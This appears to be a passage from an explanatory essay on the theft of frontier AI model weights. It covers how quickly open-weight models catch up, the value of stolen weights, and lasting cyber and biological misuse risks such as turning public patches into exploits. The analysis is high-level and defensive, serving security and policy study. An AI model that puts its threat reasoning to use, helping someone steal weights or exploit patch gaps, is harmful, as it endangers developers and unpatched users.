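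*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes, as its most extreme option, building the weights permanently into a chip's circuits so that nobody can separate the model from the hardware. A model stolen in this form would be much more like a stolen aircraft. The thief would have one copy per chip, the maker could notice that a chip was missing, and only the maker could replace a broken one. But the maker would have to manufacture new chips for every new version of the model, and would still need to guard the file used to make them.

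## How soon is a stolen model overtaken, and does that end the danger?

Iran was still flying F-14s more than forty years after it lost the maker's support, partly because a new type of fighter takes a decade or more to develop. A frontier model leads for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 led with 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159 in April 2026. The top score rose at least six times in those eight and a half months, and no model held the lead for more than 15 weeks.

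Once a newer closed model surpasses a stolen one, the thief no longer has the best model in the world, but still has a better one than anyone else can run without a developer's oversight. That advantage ends when someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The newest figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He took the best open model's score and found the first day on which a closed model on public sale had reached it. If $F(s)$ is the best closed score on day $s$ and $O(t)$ is the best open score on day $t$, the lag is

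$$L(t) = t - \min\{s : F(s) \ge O(t)\}$$

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It varied a lot between releases:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
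|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January. *Open-weight models*, its dated list of findings, includes an October 2025 estimate of about three months. As of late November 2026, the list had no general figure newer than May's.

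Open models trail further behind in hacking. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The open model GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. In its tests of models from 2025, open models had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

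In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, was six to seven months behind. The two studies used different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened since July.

A single test can make the gap look much smaller. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and Fable's safeguards may have lowered its score. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become nearly eight. The analysis also warns that private tests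 could overstate the gap because some companies host open models badly.

Individual models can also jump further ahead than the average suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. Someone who stole it that month would have had an unusually long lead. The British and American governments' testing institutes later tested Kimi K3 on writing exploits for flaws in Chrome. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

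The lag could grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November 2026 that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, might fall up to nine months behind. It cited tighter US limits on Chinese developers renting chips in other Asian countries, and American developers' improved defences against distillation. A week later, Raschka still measured a lag of about three months. If the forecast is right, policies that slow Chinese developers would also keep a stolen American model valuable for longer, which would strengthen the motive to steal one.

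### A worked example

Suppose someone copied GPT-5.5 Pro on the day of its release, and the best closed score then rose steadily by 15 points a year. This is slightly faster than the 13 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. After $t$ months the stolen model would trail the frontier by

$$G(t) = 15 \times \frac{t}{12}$$

points, which is 5 after four months and 15 after twelve. If open models stayed eight points behind the best closed model, the scores would be:

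| Months since the theft | Stolen model | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 159 | 151 |
| 4 | 159 | 164 | 156 |
| 12 | 159 | 174 | 166 |

The open models would catch up when $G(t) = 8$, after about 6.4 months. A year after the theft, the stolen model would be worse than the best open model.

GPT-5.5 Pro scores roughly five points above GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out four months earlier, and roughly fifteen points above Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025. The five-point gap is hard to measure because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro alone runs from 156 to 167.

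The catch-up time of 6.4 months is longer than the four-month lag that Epoch AI reported for the same eight-point gap. The frontier rises in jumps, so an average rate converts points to months only roughly. Four to six months is a fair guess at how long the stolen model would stay ahead of the free ones. A skilled thief could extend that lead a little with fine-tuning and better tools.

### What are stolen weights worth?

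Banerjee argues that weights are worth little to a thief if open models are only a couple of months behind. He also doubts that the thief would learn much about building AI, because weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how the maker trained it. An exception would be a model trained on the maker's internal documents, because it might repeat trade secrets if asked the right questions. One reader of his essay doubted that current models are trained on such documents.

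RAND (2024) treats the theft of weights as a grave loss, calling them the "crown jewels" of an AI company. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND notes that a thief who has the weights needs little else to use them without restrictions.

RAND values a stolen model by what it cost to make and how easily someone could abuse it, whereas Banerjee compares it with what the thief could have got for free. Banerjee's measure is better for predicting what a thief would pay, since nobody pays $100 million for something slightly better than a free download. RAND accepts part of this, because it sees no point in guarding particular copies of a model once the weights are public. But RAND was writing about harm to the public, where a few months' lead can matter a great deal.

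The best evidence for this comes from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. A thief with the same model in the same months could have found many of those flaws and kept quiet about them. By late September, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help, though Fasano and colleagues don't claim it did so equally well. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's maker, but open models were also several months behind in the independent tests of hacking ability.

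Banerjee makes an exception for models that a developer uses internally and hasn't released. He imagines a future model that makes OpenAI's own AI research five times faster, and thinks that a country behind in the race could use a stolen copy to catch up. This assumes that the thief would get the same speed-up as the maker. If the model speeds up a share $f$ of the research by a factor of $m$, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

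$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/m}$$

If half the thief's research time went on waiting for experiments on scarce chips, a model that did the rest of the work five times faster would make research only about 1.7 times faster overall. A thief with plenty of chips would gain much more, so the theft of an unreleased model would probably matter most if the thief were a large state with its own AI industry. Khanna's warning that China could wipe out the American lead at a click fits this case better than the theft of a model already on sale. Even then, the American developer would keep its staff, its chips and whatever model it was training next.

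### An overtaken model can do everything it did before

The ECI example concerns relative capability, how a model compares with others. Absolute capability is what the model can do, and newer models don't reduce it. Let $C$ be the stolen model's ability at some harmful task and $D(t)$ the ability that someone needs to succeed at it at time $t$. The model is still dangerous as long as

$$C \ge D(t)$$

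This condition does not include the frontier, so a better closed model can make a stolen one less dangerous only by helping defenders raise $D(t)$. An F-14, by contrast, has to fight other aircraft, so a better enemy fighter directly makes it less useful.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. When an equally capable open model appears, the marginal risk from the stolen copy falls to nearly zero. But the total danger has probably grown, because the same ability is now available to everyone instead of one thief. Models with that ability also soon become easier to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

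An open model with the same overall score as a stolen one may still be worse at the tasks that worry people most. Its developer could have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, or put less effort into training it to hack. Someone with the stolen weights would then keep a dangerous advantage for longer than the lag in overall scores suggests.

For ordinary work, a thief would often do better to switch to a newer open model. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older Claude models that GLM-5.2 matched. These prices include the companies' profits, so they are only a rough guide to what a thief would pay to run the models.

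### Defenders can fix software, but slowly

In hacking, defenders can raise $D(t)$ by finding and fixing the flaws that a stolen model might use. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it fixed in all of 2025, and sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Someone who had stolen Opus 4.6 to attack Firefox would have found those flaws fixed on any updated computer. A newer model can probably find most of the flaws an older one can, so defenders with good access to frontier models should gradually get ahead of a stolen model.

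This works only after people install the fixes. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can read a fix before the update containing it reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to make. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, a stronger model, and got eight working exploits. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier but could still be used to attack people who hadn't updated, and so could a stolen model of similar age.

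The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand lists old systems and slow patching among the weaknesses that AI will be especially good at exploiting, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

People disagree about who benefits when strong models spread. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue seems right about companies with good security staff, and Papadatos about hospitals. A stolen model would therefore probably become useless against a well-run bank long before it became useless against a hospital.

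### Biological misuse has no simple patch

Protecting people from a new disease takes much longer than updating software. Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but the first approval in Britain still came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and most of the world waited longer. Governments could improve disease monitoring, stockpile protective equipment and check orders for dangerous genetic material, but all of these take years and money. If a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could probably still do so long after better models had come out. This conclusion is inferred from how the defences work. Firefox's record supports the argument about software, but there is no comparable measurement of $D(t)$ for biology.

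The evidence on what models contribute is better, though also limited. Zhang describes the tests OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and fixing failed experiments, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Other leading open models did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

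On that test, a thief would have gained almost nothing by stealing the closed model instead of downloading an open one. But the models scored so close to the experts that the test had little room to show differences between them, and closed models have improved since. Good answers also don't provide the materials, equipment and practical skill that laboratory work needs.

In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. That is much weaker than showing that the model had this ability, but if it did, every copy still has it.

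### Haste and repeated theft

If an operator expects a stolen model to be better than the free ones for about six months, two months of testing would use up about a third of that time. An airline that spent two months inspecting an aircraft it expected to fly for 25 years would lose less than one per cent of the aircraft's useful life. The operator of the stolen model therefore has a stronger reason than the airline to skip tests, including searches for backdoors and checks that fine-tuning hasn't damaged the model. A spy agency might connect a barely tested model to its own files to avoid losing part of its advantage.

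The pressure to use a stolen model quickly depends on the thief's purpose. Someone who wants to exploit unknown software flaws has to act before defenders find them. A ministry that wants to summarise old documents has no such deadline, and a terrorist group that wants help with a biological weapon may not have one either. Haste can also expose the theft, since a sudden wave of unusually skilled attacks might lead investigators to suspect a stolen model. There is no public record of how a thief has weighed these considerations with a frontier model, so all of this is inferred from incentives.

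A thief who needs to stay near the frontier would have to steal again every few months. Each theft would risk discovery, as each purchase of smuggled F-14 parts did for Iran. If the maker had a 20 per cent chance of noticing each theft, independently of the others, a thief who stole twice a year for three years would have about a 26 per cent chance ($0.8^6$) of going unnoticed.

Banerjee says a thief might get only one chance, because the maker would tighten security afterwards, though he wouldn't be surprised if thieves got many. A spy employed by the maker might copy several models before anybody noticed the first theft. A thief who expects only one chance has a reason to wait for an especially valuable model, such as an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. A year without a theft therefore doesn't prove that nobody is inside the maker's network.

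Most criminals would have little reason to steal a second time, because by then they could download an open model that is as good. Repeated theft makes sense mainly for a state that wants to compete with the leading developers, or for anyone who needs an ability that open models still lack. A group that already has everything it needs for one attack does not need to steal again.
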